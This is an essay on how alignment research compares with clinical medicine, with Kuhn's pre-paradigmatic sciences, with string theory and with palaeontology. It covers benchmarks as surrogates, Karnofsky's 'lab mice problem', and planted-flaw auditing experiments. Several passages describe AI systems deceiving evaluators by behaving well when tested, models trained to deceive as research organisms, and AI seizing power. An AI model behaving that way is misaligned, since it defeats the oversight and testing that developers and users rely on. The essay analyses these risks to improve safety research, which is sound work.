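Philosophers of medicine usually take this case to show that trials are better evidence than reasoning from mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes a rival reading by the philosopher Bennett Holman, who blames the drug industry's influence over the research and doesn't think the case discredits mechanistic reasoning. Both readings raise concerns for alignment research, where AI companies do much of the testing of their own models.

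Doctors call a measurement like the count of extra beats a surrogate endpoint, meaning a proxy for the outcome patients care about. An alignment benchmark, a standard set of tasks for scoring a model's behaviour, is also a surrogate, because it stands in for behaviour that nobody can safely test. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes such scores as a "proxy-of-a-proxy", because researchers first turn an abstract idea such as honesty into a set of prompts, then reduce the answers to a number. In 68% of the benchmarks it surveyed, the model gets one message and gives one reply, which is not how people use AI when safety is at stake.

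A benchmark can predict behaviour well across models and still be a bad guide to which training methods work. Patients with more extra heartbeats died more often, but a doctor choosing a drug needs to know whether the drugs that suppress more of these beats also prevent more deaths. Likewise, models with higher honesty scores might deceive people less, yet a training method that raises the score might do nothing to reduce deception.

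Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, applies this distinction to AI products. To learn whether changes in a score predict changes in the real outcome, a team needs a record of many past changes, with both effects measured for each. Noise makes the link look weaker than it is. If *R*² is the share of the variation in real effects that the score's effects account for, then

observed *R*² = reliability of score effects × reliability of outcome effects × true *R*².

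With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, a true *R*² of 0.6 is measured as 0.24. But a weak link isn't always due to measurement noise. Schultzberg tried the method on 183 changes from the archive of Upworthy, a website that tested its headlines on readers. The measurements were precise and the link was still weak, so his illustrative decision rule would have sent every change to a live test.

Headlines are too different from alignment for the Upworthy result to serve as an estimate of how misleading alignment benchmarks are. A more serious problem is that the method requires a record of past training changes and their real outcomes. No such record exists for a failure such as an AI seizing power, and collecting one would mean letting such failures happen.

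### Lab mice and future diseases

Encainide and flecainide killed people in a trial that was supposed to help them, but medicine recovered, and doctors learned from the mistake. They had data from well over a thousand similar patients. Even so, the result applied only to patients like those in the trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the result from heart-attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions. Alignment researchers want to make a larger extrapolation, from today's models to much more capable ones.

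Holden Karnofsky calls one version of this the "lab mice problem" in Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*. When he wrote, AI systems could barely deceive or manipulate their supervisors, and he compared studying deception in them to studying human medicine using only mice. He thought the problem was temporary but feared that, once suitable systems existed, companies would deploy them too fast for anyone to study them properly. He suggested building better model organisms, if necessary by training models to deceive. Researchers have since done so, and by 2025 Amodei could point to many experiments in which models lied or deceived, though in somewhat artificial conditions. The models available for study are now closer to the systems Karnofsky was worried about, but they are not yet those systems.

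Karnofsky contrasts medicine with alignment rather than treating it as a model. He lists it among the fields where testing is fairly straightforward, because drugs go from test tube to animals to humans and each stage predicts the next reasonably well. This overstates how well testing works in medicine, since most drugs that look promising in animals and enter human trials never win approval. His contrast is stronger on whether the subject can adapt to the test. An infection doesn't clear up during a trial to deceive the doctors, but a capable AI might behave well during testing to deceive its evaluators. Karnofsky compares such an AI to Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times while hiding his doping from the testers. Blinding, which stops patients' expectations from distorting a trial, doesn't help when the subject can tell from the questions that it is being tested.

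Shimi makes a bleaker medical comparison, likening alignment research to curing a disease that has not appeared yet. Researchers can't collect data on such a disease or try drugs against it, so they lack most of what makes medical research reliable. Shimi concludes that alignment researchers will have to borrow ways of getting knowledge from many fields and be careful about what each can establish, but not that the task is hopeless.

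Medicine has done something like this. Before Covid-19 existed, researchers working on a related coronavirus, MERS, had found a way to stabilise the spike protein that such viruses use to enter cells, and several Covid-19 vaccines used their method. This is encouraging for people who work on today's models in the hope that the lessons will transfer. But the new virus was a close relative of a known one, and the vaccines still had to go through randomised trials with tens of thousands of people before anyone relied on them. Such trials would not be available for Shimi's disease if it can kill everyone in its first outbreak.

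### A patient who can be copied

AI researchers do have some advantages over doctors. Drug trials need groups of patients because one patient cannot both take a drug and not take it, but a researcher can copy a model, alter one copy, and give both the same task a thousand times. Amodei points out that it is much easier to collect data on artificial networks than on brains. Researchers can also strengthen or weaken a concept inside a network and watch what changes. In one Anthropic experiment, a team planted a flaw in a model and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some with tools for looking inside the network. The teams could check their answers against what the first team had planted, whereas a doctor may have to wait for the autopsy to learn whether a diagnosis was right.

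Copying helps less than it seems to, because a thousand runs of one model are more like a thousand blood tests on one patient than like a thousand patients. Suppose the effect of a training method varies from one family of models to another with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each run adds noise with a standard deviation of 20 points. With *k* families and *n* runs in total, split evenly, the standard error of the average effect is

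√(10²/*k* + 20²/*n*).

That comes to 10 points with 10,000 runs on one family, but 5.1 with 400 runs spread over four families. More runs can't make up for testing too few families, and researchers who want to know about future families have no runs from them.

Looking inside the model is a better answer to the problem of the adapting subject, since hiding a plan from a scan is presumably harder than behaving well during a test. But the scan is also a surrogate, because a tool that finds planted flaws may not find flaws that arise on their own.

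### Where medicine fits best

The comparison with medicine works best for faults that are common, measurable and survivable in models that already exist, such as flattery. A developer can randomly assign users to the old model or to one trained with a new method, decide beforehand what to measure, and see whether the new model gives people more honest answers over the following weeks. The trial doesn't require a theory of flattery, and the harm is limited if the new method fails.

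Clinical medicine also fits the evaluation of tools that detect flaws in models. Doctors judge a diagnostic test by how many sick people it catches and how many healthy people it wrongly flags, and they know that the chance a positive result is correct depends on how common the disease is. Similarly, a detector might catch 90% of flawed models and wrongly flag 5% of sound ones. If researchers plant a flaw in half the models they test, about 95% of the detector's alarms will be correct. If only 1% of models have the flaw, about 15% of the alarms will be correct.

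Monitoring after release is the other good match. Trials are too small to find rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, which would mean 100,000 cases among 100 million users. Weidinger and colleagues describe how reports to an American database helped reveal heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and a change in the recommended dosing for males aged 12 to 17. *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends a similar system for AI, run by a regulator because the company that deploys a model may have reasons not to report. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor already collect cases, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that nobody has to contribute to them.

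Monitoring matters even more for AI than for drugs because, as *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) points out, a drug usually keeps the same composition, while an AI system can change with every update. A developer who releases updates based on a benchmark score alone will also stop learning whether the score still predicts anything. Schultzberg suggests running full trials on a random sample of those updates.

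## The case for fields that had no shared paradigm yet

Physics and medicine are mature sciences, with textbooks, standard methods and many settled questions. Alignment research has little of this, so many people in the field prefer to compare it with sciences at an earlier stage. They call the field pre-paradigmatic, a term from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*.

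### Electricity before Franklin

In "The Route to Normal Science", the second chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn describes how people studied light before Newton. They had no common body of belief, so each writer rebuilt the subject from its foundations. Each picked the observations that suited his theory, and argued with the other schools as much as he studied light. Kuhn considered these writers scientists, but thought that together they produced "something less than science".

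Kuhn's fullest example is electricity in the early eighteenth century. Some experimenters thought the basic phenomena were attraction and the charge produced by rubbing. They explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound and put off studying conduction. Others thought repulsion was as basic as attraction, but could explain only the simplest cases of conduction. A third group thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, and could explain conduction but had trouble with many cases of attraction and repulsion.

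Researchers who don't yet know which facts matter tend to collect whatever is at hand. Seventeenth-century catalogues of facts about heat list the warmth of dung heaps, which nobody could explain for a long time, alongside the heating of substances by mixture, which proved revealing. Such researchers also leave things out. Almost none of the early accounts of electricity mention that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again. The bounce was electrical repulsion, but it looked mechanical, so people didn't think it worth recording.

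One school of electricians held that electricity was a fluid. If so, it should be possible to bottle it, and in the early 1740s at least two people trying to do this independently invented the Leyden jar, a device that stores charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar was the best argument for his fluid theory, which became the field's first paradigm. The theory never explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other, but it did better than its rivals, and electricians could use it to tell which experiments were worth doing. They stopped arguing over fundamentals, built special equipment and studied a few phenomena in much more detail, work that Kuhn calls normal science.

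### How well alignment research fits

Shimi argues for the label by comparing how you read papers in two fields. In complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are for computers, you don't need to know who wrote a paper. The result is usually one of a few types, such as a faster algorithm or a lower bound, which is a proof that no algorithm can solve a problem in fewer than a certain number of steps. You learned in your training what each type is good for. With a new alignment paper, your best guess at how it fits into the field comes from the author's name and a few keywords, which indicate which school it belongs to.

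In a 1969 postscript to his book, Kuhn used the word "exemplars" for the solved problems from which students learn a science, such as the inclined plane and the pendulum in physics. By working through them, students learn to see a new problem as similar to an old one. Alignment researchers, unlike complexity theorists, have few exemplars that every school would accept.

Researchers also disagree about what the field is. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes that any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems counts as AI safety, then gives evidence that people in the field often speak and act as if it were narrower. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes subfields that share words such as "alignment" but differ in motivation and scope. Dovetail, a group that works on the theory of agents, sees a little more agreement. Its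 short definition, *Pre-paradigmatic*, says that researchers have no agreed concepts or methods but do broadly agree on a cluster of problems that need a paradigm.

Researchers may also agree only within their own school. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, reports that most were unfamiliar with ideas that AI safety researchers broadly accept, such as instrumental convergence, the usual name for Bostrom's claim about self-preservation and resources. But only about ten respondents worked in AI safety, so the survey is better evidence that other experts don't know these ideas than that safety researchers agree on them.

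### Alchemy and phlogiston

The philosopher Eleni Angelou compares alignment research with alchemy. The alchemists agreed on what they wanted, including eternal youth and a way to turn other metals into gold, but were deeply confused about how to get it. She prefers this to a comparison with archaeology, because archaeologists share a view of how to study their subject. She suggests that alignment researchers look for their own phlogiston, which might bring them closer to their own oxygen, though she warns that no scientific revolution is a simple series of discoveries.

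Kuhn quotes Francis Bacon's remark that "truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion." Phlogiston theory is an example. Chemists believed that materials released a substance called phlogiston when they burned. No such substance exists, but the theory was useful because it treated burning, rusting and the smelting of ores as versions of one process. It also made it puzzling that metals gain weight when they turn to a powdery ash in air, since they were supposed to be losing something. In the 1770s Antoine Lavoisier explained the gain by arguing that metals take up part of the air, which he later named oxygen.

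An alignment theory that played the role phlogiston played in chemistry would therefore have to be specific enough for everyone to see where it fails. Expected utility theory doesn't yet qualify, at least as a theory of large neural networks, because Ngo and Yudkowsky could not agree on what observation would count against it.

Alchemy is an awkward comparison, however, because chemists succeeded partly by giving up on gold and studying whatever they could make progress on. Physicists finally made gold from mercury in 1941, using neutrons, long after chemists had stopped trying. Alignment researchers could similarly build an excellent science of neural networks without learning how to control a system smarter than its makers. But they can't drop their original goal as the chemists did, because it is the reason the field exists.

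### A forecast from 2023

Alexey Guzey (2023), in *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry*, thought the change had begun. He had long found the field weird and stuck, but he changed his mind because of a method that Collin Burns and colleagues had published the year before. The method looks for what a language model "believes" without using any human-labelled answers.

The method takes a question and writes it out twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". It then looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity that assigns each version a probability of being true, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and makes the following as small as possible across many questions:

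(*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1)² + min(*p*₁, *p*₂)²

The first part is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second part rules out the trivial solution of giving both 50%. Since nobody has to supply the right answers, the method might still work on questions no human can answer, which is why Guzey was so impressed. He didn't expect it to solve alignment, and he admitted that he didn't know whether the field was turning into chemistry.

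His main evidence has not held up well. In late 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out that any property one version has and the other lacks makes the formula's value as small as truth does. When they added a fictional character's opinion to the text, the method tended to recover that opinion instead of the right answer.

Guzey's broader forecast has done better. Researchers now run many more experiments, and *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, such as how well they follow their developers' written specifications. It adds that the improvement is too small for the rising stakes and that models are still not fully robust to people who try to trick them. This is real progress in measurement, but the early catalogues of heat were also full of measurements and observations.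 Alignment researchers still have no accepted theory of which measurements will matter for much more capable systems.

### The dispute over interpretability

Some researchers think at least one part of alignment research already has a paradigm. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network does by finding the mechanisms inside it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that people often call this work pre-paradigmatic and that several of its foundational problems remain open. Sharkey (2025) argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that it never was, because it inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the tradition of modelling thought with networks of simple units.

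Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher, points to concepts the field inherited from neuroscience, such as the idea that a network represents things and spreads each representation over many neurons. He also points to similar methods, since neuroscientists burn or cool brain tissue to see what stops working, and interpretability researchers switch off parts of a network for the same reason. The two fields' standards also match. In 2005, neuroscientists reported a neuron that responds to Jennifer Aniston, and in 2021, AI researchers reported an artificial neuron that responds to Donald Trump.

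Sharkey describes two "waves" within this paradigm. Until about 2021, researchers tried to work out what each neuron detects, but they kept finding neurons that respond to several unrelated things. From 2022, they adopted the explanation that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern of activity across many neurons. They call these patterns features, and they trained sparse autoencoders to find them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a long list of patterns and rebuilds the first network's activity from only a few of them at a time.

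This ran into trouble too. A small autoencoder might find a feature for dogs, while a larger one splits it into poodles and golden retrievers, with no natural place to stop. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science* recounts that in March 2025 a Google DeepMind team found these features worse than simpler methods at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, and gave the research a lower priority. Sharkey calls this a crisis, which in Kuhn's scheme can happen only to a field that has a paradigm. He hopes splitting up a network's weights, instead of its activity, will lead to a third wave, but says it hasn't yet.

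A commenter with a background in neuroscience replied to Sharkey that many of the inherited ideas date from a time when neuroscientists and AI researchers worked closely together, so crediting them to neuroscience is a stretch. The commenter added that scientists in almost every field switch off part of a system to see what happens.

The 2024 essay *mech interp lacks good paradigms* scored candidate paradigms on how well supported, how general and how open to further work they are. A mathematical account of how transformers, the networks behind language models, do their calculations scored highest. But the essay compared this account to a complete description of an animal's chemistry, from which you couldn't tell whether the animal has goals. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews problems that the field might prioritise, and both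 sides can cite it. Having a shared list of problems suggests that the field has a paradigm, but some of the problems are foundational, which suggests that the paradigm isn't a very good one.

Sharkey concedes that the question is partly subjective, and that interpretability could well be pre-paradigmatic if you view it as a branch of machine learning. When another researcher asked what people should do differently if he is right, he wasn't sure that anything should change. Another commenter asked what to call a field that has no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter, which seems to be what most people mean by "pre-paradigmatic". Sharkey gives little reassurance that interpretability's paradigm is satisfactory, since he thinks that computational neuroscience, its source, has not made a huge amount of progress in many years.

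### Wanting a paradigm too soon

The confusion goes beyond interpretability. In an online conversation about paradigms, one participant said that people who call alignment pre-paradigmatic don't seem to share a precise meaning, and that most of them haven't read Kuhn. This participant had once wanted the field to become paradigmatic, but now wanted it to be good at making and replacing paradigms. The other participant doubted that anyone can aim for a good paradigm.

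Shimi accepts that alignment is pre-paradigmatic but doesn't think the field should look for a single paradigm. He sees two ways to get one and dislikes both. Researchers could agree to study some basic concept, such as agency, in the hope that alignment becomes easy once they understand it. But a science's first paradigm usually can't handle the questions that later generations consider fundamental, and replacing it takes decades or centuries. Researchers could instead settle on definitions of "AI" and "well-behaved" and work only within them. That would make progress easy to measure, but nobody knows enough yet to say whether it would be progress on the right problem. Shimi would let several paradigms coexist for each part of the problem.

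Kuhn would probably have agreed that the field can't hurry. Replying to his critics in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), he said he had no therapy for turning a "proto-science" into a science, and that social scientists who hoped to do it by first legislating agreement on fundamentals had misunderstood him. He advised researchers in such fields to keep criticising one another's foundations, though he didn't expect this to give them the steady progress of physics. In the same volume, Paul Feyerabend rejected the idea that sciences go through separate stages. He thought puzzle-solving and criticism of fundamentals go on side by side even in mature sciences. If he was right, rival schools alone don't show that a field is immature.

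*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that high stakes can reward premature consensus, which is a particular concern for alignment researchers. Kuhn held that scientists choose between theories by shared but imprecise values, such as accuracy, simplicity and scope. The paper would add to these values the safety margin that remains under worst-case uncertainty. Early electrical researchers could accept Franklin's theory while it still failed to explain why negatively charged bodies repel each other, because nobody's life depended on that gap.

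### The fields that never matured

Pre-paradigmatic fields are a problematic reference class for a forecast because the "pre" implies that a paradigm came later. Historians apply the word to the study of electricity before Franklin because they know that his work gave the field a paradigm. Kuhn's other examples include the study of heat before Joseph Black and geology before James Hutton, and every field that he describes as "before" someone did mature. A base rate from such a list will be 100%, regardless of how often fields with competing schools actually mature.

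Suppose that 30 fields had competing schools in 1750. Twelve of them had a paradigm by 1850, six more got one by 1950, and twelve still have none. Someone who collects pre-paradigmatic fields from history books will find only the 18 that succeeded, two thirds of them within a century. Of all 30 fields, only 60% succeeded, and 40% did so within a century, so the list makes maturity look both more certain and faster than it was.

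Guzey makes this mistake when he says that fields that go from speculation to respectability "are the norm". His examples are alchemy, aircraft and neural networks, all chosen because they eventually worked, though he does end by quoting a warning that success stories hide the many people who tried the same thing and were unlucky. Kuhn was more careful. He left open which parts of social science had a paradigm, and found it surprising that the early disagreements in a science ever disappear. He suggested that this might happen only in the fields we call sciences, but we call them sciences partly because their early disagreements disappeared.

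A fairer class would include every field that ever had competing schools, whatever became of it. It would include astrology, and also parapsychology, whose researchers have run experiments since the nineteenth century without producing a result that other scientists accept. It would also include philosophy, which matters for the parts of alignment theory that Carlsmith calls conceptual. Nobody seems to have compiled such a list, so people who call alignment pre-paradigmatic have no good estimate of how likely a paradigm is or how soon it might come.

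### Using the label without the forecast

The pre-paradigm label is more useful for deciding how much to trust results. If it fits, agreement within one school is weak evidence, because the people who agree also chose which observations to explain. Much current work will turn out to describe things that theory can't yet explain, as early accounts of heat did when they included dung heaps. Some researchers are probably leaving out details that will matter later, as early accounts of electricity left out that chaff bounces off a rubbed glass rod. The label is also a reason to let different groups commit to different approaches. The fluid theory of electricity was only one school's view and could barely explain repulsion, but people who took it seriously made the most important discovery, the Leyden jar.

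Kuhn's reply to his critics gives four conditions for maturity, which anyone can use to check whether the label still fits:

- The field makes concrete predictions about some range of phenomena.
- For some interesting part of that range, the predictions succeed consistently.
- A theory justifies the methods of prediction, explains why their success is limited, and suggests how to improve them.
- Improving them is difficult enough to challenge very talented people.

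The second condition separates Ptolemy's astronomers from the astrologers. The astronomers always predicted the planets' positions within known margins of error, whereas the astrologers were sometimes right but, with a few exceptions, couldn't say in advance which predictions would succeed. Alignment researchers would meet this condition if they could reliably say, before training, which methods will produce a model that deceives its users. They would still need a theory that explains when such predictions fail. Even then, a paradigm for today's models might not extend to much more capable ones. A whole field can also share a false paradigm, as physicists did with the aether.

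Shimi's remark about authors' names suggests an easier check, in which researchers from rival schools read a set of alignment papers with the names removed, to see whether they agree on what each paper contributes. Someone in the conversation about paradigms proposed asking which old results researchers now regard as progress, then finding out whether researchers thought so at the time. If both checks showed strong agreement, it would be hard to defend describing alignment as a field with no shared paradigm yet.

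New journals and conferences would be weaker evidence of a shared paradigm. Kuhn linked them to the arrival of a first paradigm in the sciences, but made an exception for fields such as medicine and technology, which exist mainly to meet an outside need. Alignment research is such a field, so it could have many journals while its schools still disagreed about fundamentals.

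## The case for fields without decisive experiments

Early theories of electricity lost supporters if they could not explain the Leyden jar. Philosophers who disagree about free will have no comparable experiment, and their schools have been arguing for more than two thousand years. Some people fear that disputes in alignment research will be just as hard to settle.

In 2022, Beren Millidge, the AI researcher who argued that theory usually trails practice, wanted alignment researchers to put their ingenuity into finding new kinds of evidence, because he thought fields that tried to advance by reasoning alone had a dismal record. He was responding to the view that researchers would have to solve alignment in advance, by reasoning, since nobody could safely experiment on a superhuman AI. He agreed that such experiments would be difficult.

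### How a field drifts

Millidge starts with the number of possible arguments. At each point in an argument, a thinker can take many valid next steps. With ten options at each step, there are ten billion arguments of ten steps, and hardly any of them lead anywhere useful. Millidge thinks this helps explain why people took so long to discover evolution. Offspring resemble their parents, some animals leave more offspring than others, and part of the difference comes from inherited traits. Anyone who kept animals could have noticed all this, but no one built the theory until Darwin and Wallace.

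Errors also accumulate. If each step is 95% likely to be right, a 20-step argument is right only 36% of the time. If an experiment can check the result after every fifth step, and the researcher redoes any stretch that fails, the argument will take about 26 steps on average instead of 20, but it will reach the right conclusion. Without the experiments, the researcher doesn't know which step to go back to.

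Finally, when data are scarce, many hypotheses fit them equally well. Researchers then depend heavily on their starting assumptions. If those are wrong, the field can stay stuck indefinitely, with researchers moving between hypotheses that fit the data but lacking evidence that favors the true one.

In such a field, as Millidge describes it, a charismatic founder makes most of a school's important arguments, and followers fill in details and build ever more elaborate cases against their rivals. Occasionally someone finds a position no one holds and founds a new school, which causes a temporary stir. The people inside probably find this exciting, because there is a lot of debate and the arguments steadily improve, and only someone looking back over a long period can see that little has changed.

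His historical examples include astronomy before the telescope, chemistry before the seventeenth century, medicine until roughly the twentieth, and all of theology. His current examples include much of philosophy and sociology, nearly all of political science, parts of economics, and the theories of grammar that follow Noam Chomsky. He adds high-energy particle physics more tentatively. Particle physicists are about as mathematically gifted as any group, so if he is right about them, alignment researchers can't rely on talent to keep their own field from going wrong.

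The list is a set of impressions, and some of the entries are doubtful. Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses from observations Tycho Brahe made without a telescope. Evolution is an awkward example too, because people had the evidence for thousands of years and lacked the idea. It shows how hard it is to find a good argument, but it doesn't show that more data would have helped.

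Mathematics is a stronger counterexample to Millidge's argument. Mathematicians have made progress for over two thousand years with hardly any experiments, because proofs let others find mistakes. His argument therefore applies only to work that neither experiments nor proofs can check, which Carlsmith calls conceptual research. An alignment theorist who proves a theorem is protected from drift in the theorem itself, but can still drift when deciding what it implies about real AI systems.

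Millidge suspected that alignment research was beginning to fall into the pattern. He did not think it was already stuck, because it was young and still got some evidence from machine learning.

### Why bad ideas die in biology

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, explains stuck fields differently. People can judge an idea by new outside evidence, or by their own sense of whether it is plausible, elegant and consistent with what they already know. Some people are much better than others at the second kind of judgment. In a science such as biology, these good judges often work out the answer early, from hints and indirect evidence, but the others don't believe them. The good judges then gather more and more direct evidence until even the poor judges have to accept the answer.

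Byrnes's example is plate tectonics. In 1912 Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. He pointed to the matching coastlines of Africa and South America and the similar fossils and rocks on both sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists rejected the idea for decades, partly because he could not explain well what would move a continent.

By the mid-1960s, researchers had found stripes of rock on the ocean floor that were magnetized in alternating directions. The stripes on one side of a mid-ocean ridge mirrored those on the other. Cooling lava preserves the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, which occasionally reverses, so the stripes showed that new sea floor was forming at the ridges and spreading outwards. Within a few years, most geologists had accepted that the continents move.

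Philosophers rarely get evidence like this, which Byrnes thinks is why bad ideas in philosophy are never abandoned. If nobody can show that an idea is bad, philosophers also won't come to agree on who judges ideas poorly, and those people can rise through the profession and hire others like themselves.

Byrnes's account is more hopeful than Millidge's about individuals. Millidge expects even very able people to go wrong without data, while Byrnes allows that some of them have the right answer and can't convince the rest. Someone may already be right about how to align a superhuman AI, but outsiders would have trouble telling who. Before the evidence came in, Wegener would have looked to them like many other people with a bold theory and some suggestive facts.

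### Trusting string theory without tests

High-energy physics is the most interesting field on Millidge's list because it once had plenty of data. For most of the twentieth century, physicists could expect someone to test a new theory within a reasonable time, but string theorists can't. They replace point-like particles with tiny vibrating strings, which lets them treat gravity together with the other forces. In *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*, the philosopher Richard Dawid accepts that nobody can expect to test the theory's characteristic predictions in the foreseeable future, and that decades of intense work have not come close to completing the theory.

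Physicists have also begun to quarrel in public, as Millidge would expect. The historian Jeroen van Dongen (2021) points out in *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* that physics had no tradition of public quarrels. One dispute is over inflation, the theory that the very early universe expanded dramatically. In 2017 three cosmologists accused its supporters of moving towards a "non-empirical science". Alan Guth, who helped invent the theory, and 32 others replied that observations had borne out several of its key predictions. Van Dongen sees such disputes as signs that physicists no longer agree on what counts as evidence.

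Dawid nevertheless thinks that physicists can have good reasons to trust a theory before anyone tests it. Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, gives three:

- Scientists have searched long and hard for another theory that solves the same problem, and have found none.
- The theory explains things that nobody designed it to explain. String theorists, for example, have accounted for the entropy of certain black holes by counting the microscopic states that the theory allows.
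- Similar theories in the same field have tended to pass their tests once somebody could run them.

Each of these is evidence that very few possible theories fit what physicists already know. If so, physicists who search for rivals to their theory will usually find none, and the theory they have stands a good chance of being right. It will probably also solve several problems at once, because there are more problems than theories.

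Dawid admits that none of the three arguments is worth much alone. A failed search, for instance, might only show that physicists aren't clever enough to find the rivals. Suppose they start out thinking there is a 20% chance that a theory has no rivals. If it has some, able physicists would still miss them 30% of the time. After a fruitless search, the chance that there are none rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 45%.

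If the problem is so hard that they would miss existing rivals 90% of the time, it rises only to 22%.

The field's past record helps tell these situations apart. If its theories without known rivals have usually passed their tests, its physicists are probably good at finding rivals where they exist. The best example is the Higgs mechanism, which explains how elementary particles get their mass. Almost all physicists trusted it for years before experimenters found the Higgs boson in 2012.

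The argument from past success needs a reference class, and Dawid suggests using earlier theories that also had no known alternatives. He concedes that it is "particularly tricky" to say whether string theory belongs with the standard model, the established theory of particles, because string theory is much harder and physicists understand it less well. He argues that string theory's unexpected explanations show that physicists understand the area well enough to justify the comparison.

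Much of the criticism concerns this class. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) objects that a few famous successes prove nothing without a success rate, which requires also counting the failed theories that physicists had trusted for the same reasons. Nowry (2024) suggests one such failure, arguing that Dawid's reasoning would have supported Henri Poincaré's theory of the aether just as well. Van Dongen doubts that general relativity, one of the likely successes, is a good example of a theory that people trusted without tests or rivals. Einstein was checking it against the orbit of Mercury while he was still developing it, and other theories of gravity were in circulation.

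Even people who use Dawid's method and accept the same record of past successes disagree about which theories are similar enough to belong in the class. Wolf (2023), in *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment*, argues that past successes support a new theory most strongly when well-tested physics would be inconsistent without it. The Higgs mechanism met that standard. Inflation mostly offers better explanations of things the older cosmology could already accommodate, so Wolf thinks the record doesn't support it much. Dawid and a co-author had assessed inflation more favourably.

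Wolf also describes the philosopher Cristin Chall's objection that string theory has to reproduce the standard model's successes anyway, so counting them as a good track record counts them twice. Dawid answers that a field's tendency to succeed is a separate fact about the world, which neither theory predicts. That seems a fair answer, but it doesn't help anyone decide which theories to count. *What Naturalness Measures* (2026) raises a related doubt about naturalness, the principle that a good theory shouldn't need finely adjusted constants. The paper argues that the principle has a real track record, but that this record doesn't support the conclusion its defenders need.

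In *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016), the physicist Carlo Rovelli disputes the claim that string theory has no rivals. He works on one, loop quantum gravity, whose supporters make the same claim for it. He argues that any theory lacks alternatives under suitable assumptions, which may be wrong. He adds that string theorists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find supersymmetric particles (partners of the known ones), and it didn't. A success would have raised their confidence, so by the rules of probability the failure should have lowered it. Yet Joe Polchinski, a leading string theorist, put the probability that the theory is correct at 98.5%.

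Dawid does not claim that arguments like his can settle the matter, and says they have never done so in any science. In *Meta-Empirical Confirmation* (Dawid, 2020), he adds that taking such arguments seriously is a reason to pursue rival theories, not to suppress them. He also thinks the case for string theory looks no weaker than it did 25 years ago, although its supporters in the 1990s were too optimistic about completing the theory.

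Dawid is right that evidence can support a theory before it has been tested, as it did for the Higgs mechanism. But he says that such evidence becomes significant only when other theories in the field have passed tests. Particle physicists have the standard model, whereas alignment theorists have many rival theories and no comparable record of theories about highly capable systems that later proved correct. They also need to be more confident in a theory than string theorists do. Rovelli remarks that no sensible person would stake their life on a prediction of string theory, and a developer who relied on an untested alignment theory could be risking everyone's lives.

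### Settling a dispute without an experiment

Palaeontologists can't rerun the extinction of the dinosaurs, but they have largely agreed on what caused it. In *Common cause explanation and the search for a smoking gun* (2013), the philosopher Carol Cleland uses this case to show how scientists study the past. They come up with rival explanations for a puzzling set of traces, then look for a "smoking gun", a further trace that one explanation accounts for much better than the others.

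Before 1980, the proposed causes of the extinction at the end of the Cretaceous included disease, climate change, volcanic eruptions, a nearby supernova and a meteorite, and many palaeontologists thought they would never know which was right. Then Luis and Walter Alvarez, who were trying to find out how long a thin layer of rock from that time had taken to form, discovered that it contained far more iridium than they expected. This metal is rare in the Earth's crust but more plentiful in many meteorites and deep inside the Earth, so an impact and massive eruptions became the main candidates. Geologists next found quartz grains in the layer with a cross-hatched pattern of fractures, which they had seen only in meteor craters and at the sites of nuclear explosions. Most of them concluded that a huge meteorite had struck.

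Many palaeontologists still doubted that the impact had caused the extinction, since some fossils suggested that species were already dying out. Peter Ward searched Spanish sea cliffs for ammonites, shelled relatives of squid, and found none in the ten metres below the layer, so they seemed to have disappeared tens of thousands of years before the impact. But a short distance up the coast in France, he found many within a metre of the layer. Other researchers found that the pollen of flowering plants stops at the layer and that fern spores replace it. Ferns quickly colonise devastated ground, as botanists saw after Mount St Helens erupted. Evidence of this kind persuaded most of the doubters.

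No single prediction decided the matter. If Ward had found nothing in France either, believers in the impact could have said that the ammonites there had died out early too. Researchers lost interest in the disease hypothesis without disproving it, because an impact explained so much more.

Cleland thinks the method works because of a difference between past and future that the philosopher David Lewis called the asymmetry of overdetermination. An event usually leaves many separate effects, and a small sample of them is enough to show that it happened. Geologists can infer an ancient eruption from a little of its ash and lava. Predicting the next one is much harder, because an eruption depends on many conditions and the absence of any one could prevent it. Cleland also gives the example of a shooting, which the killer could have prevented by not firing the gun, but can hide afterwards only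 by removing every fingerprint, footprint and flake of skin separately.

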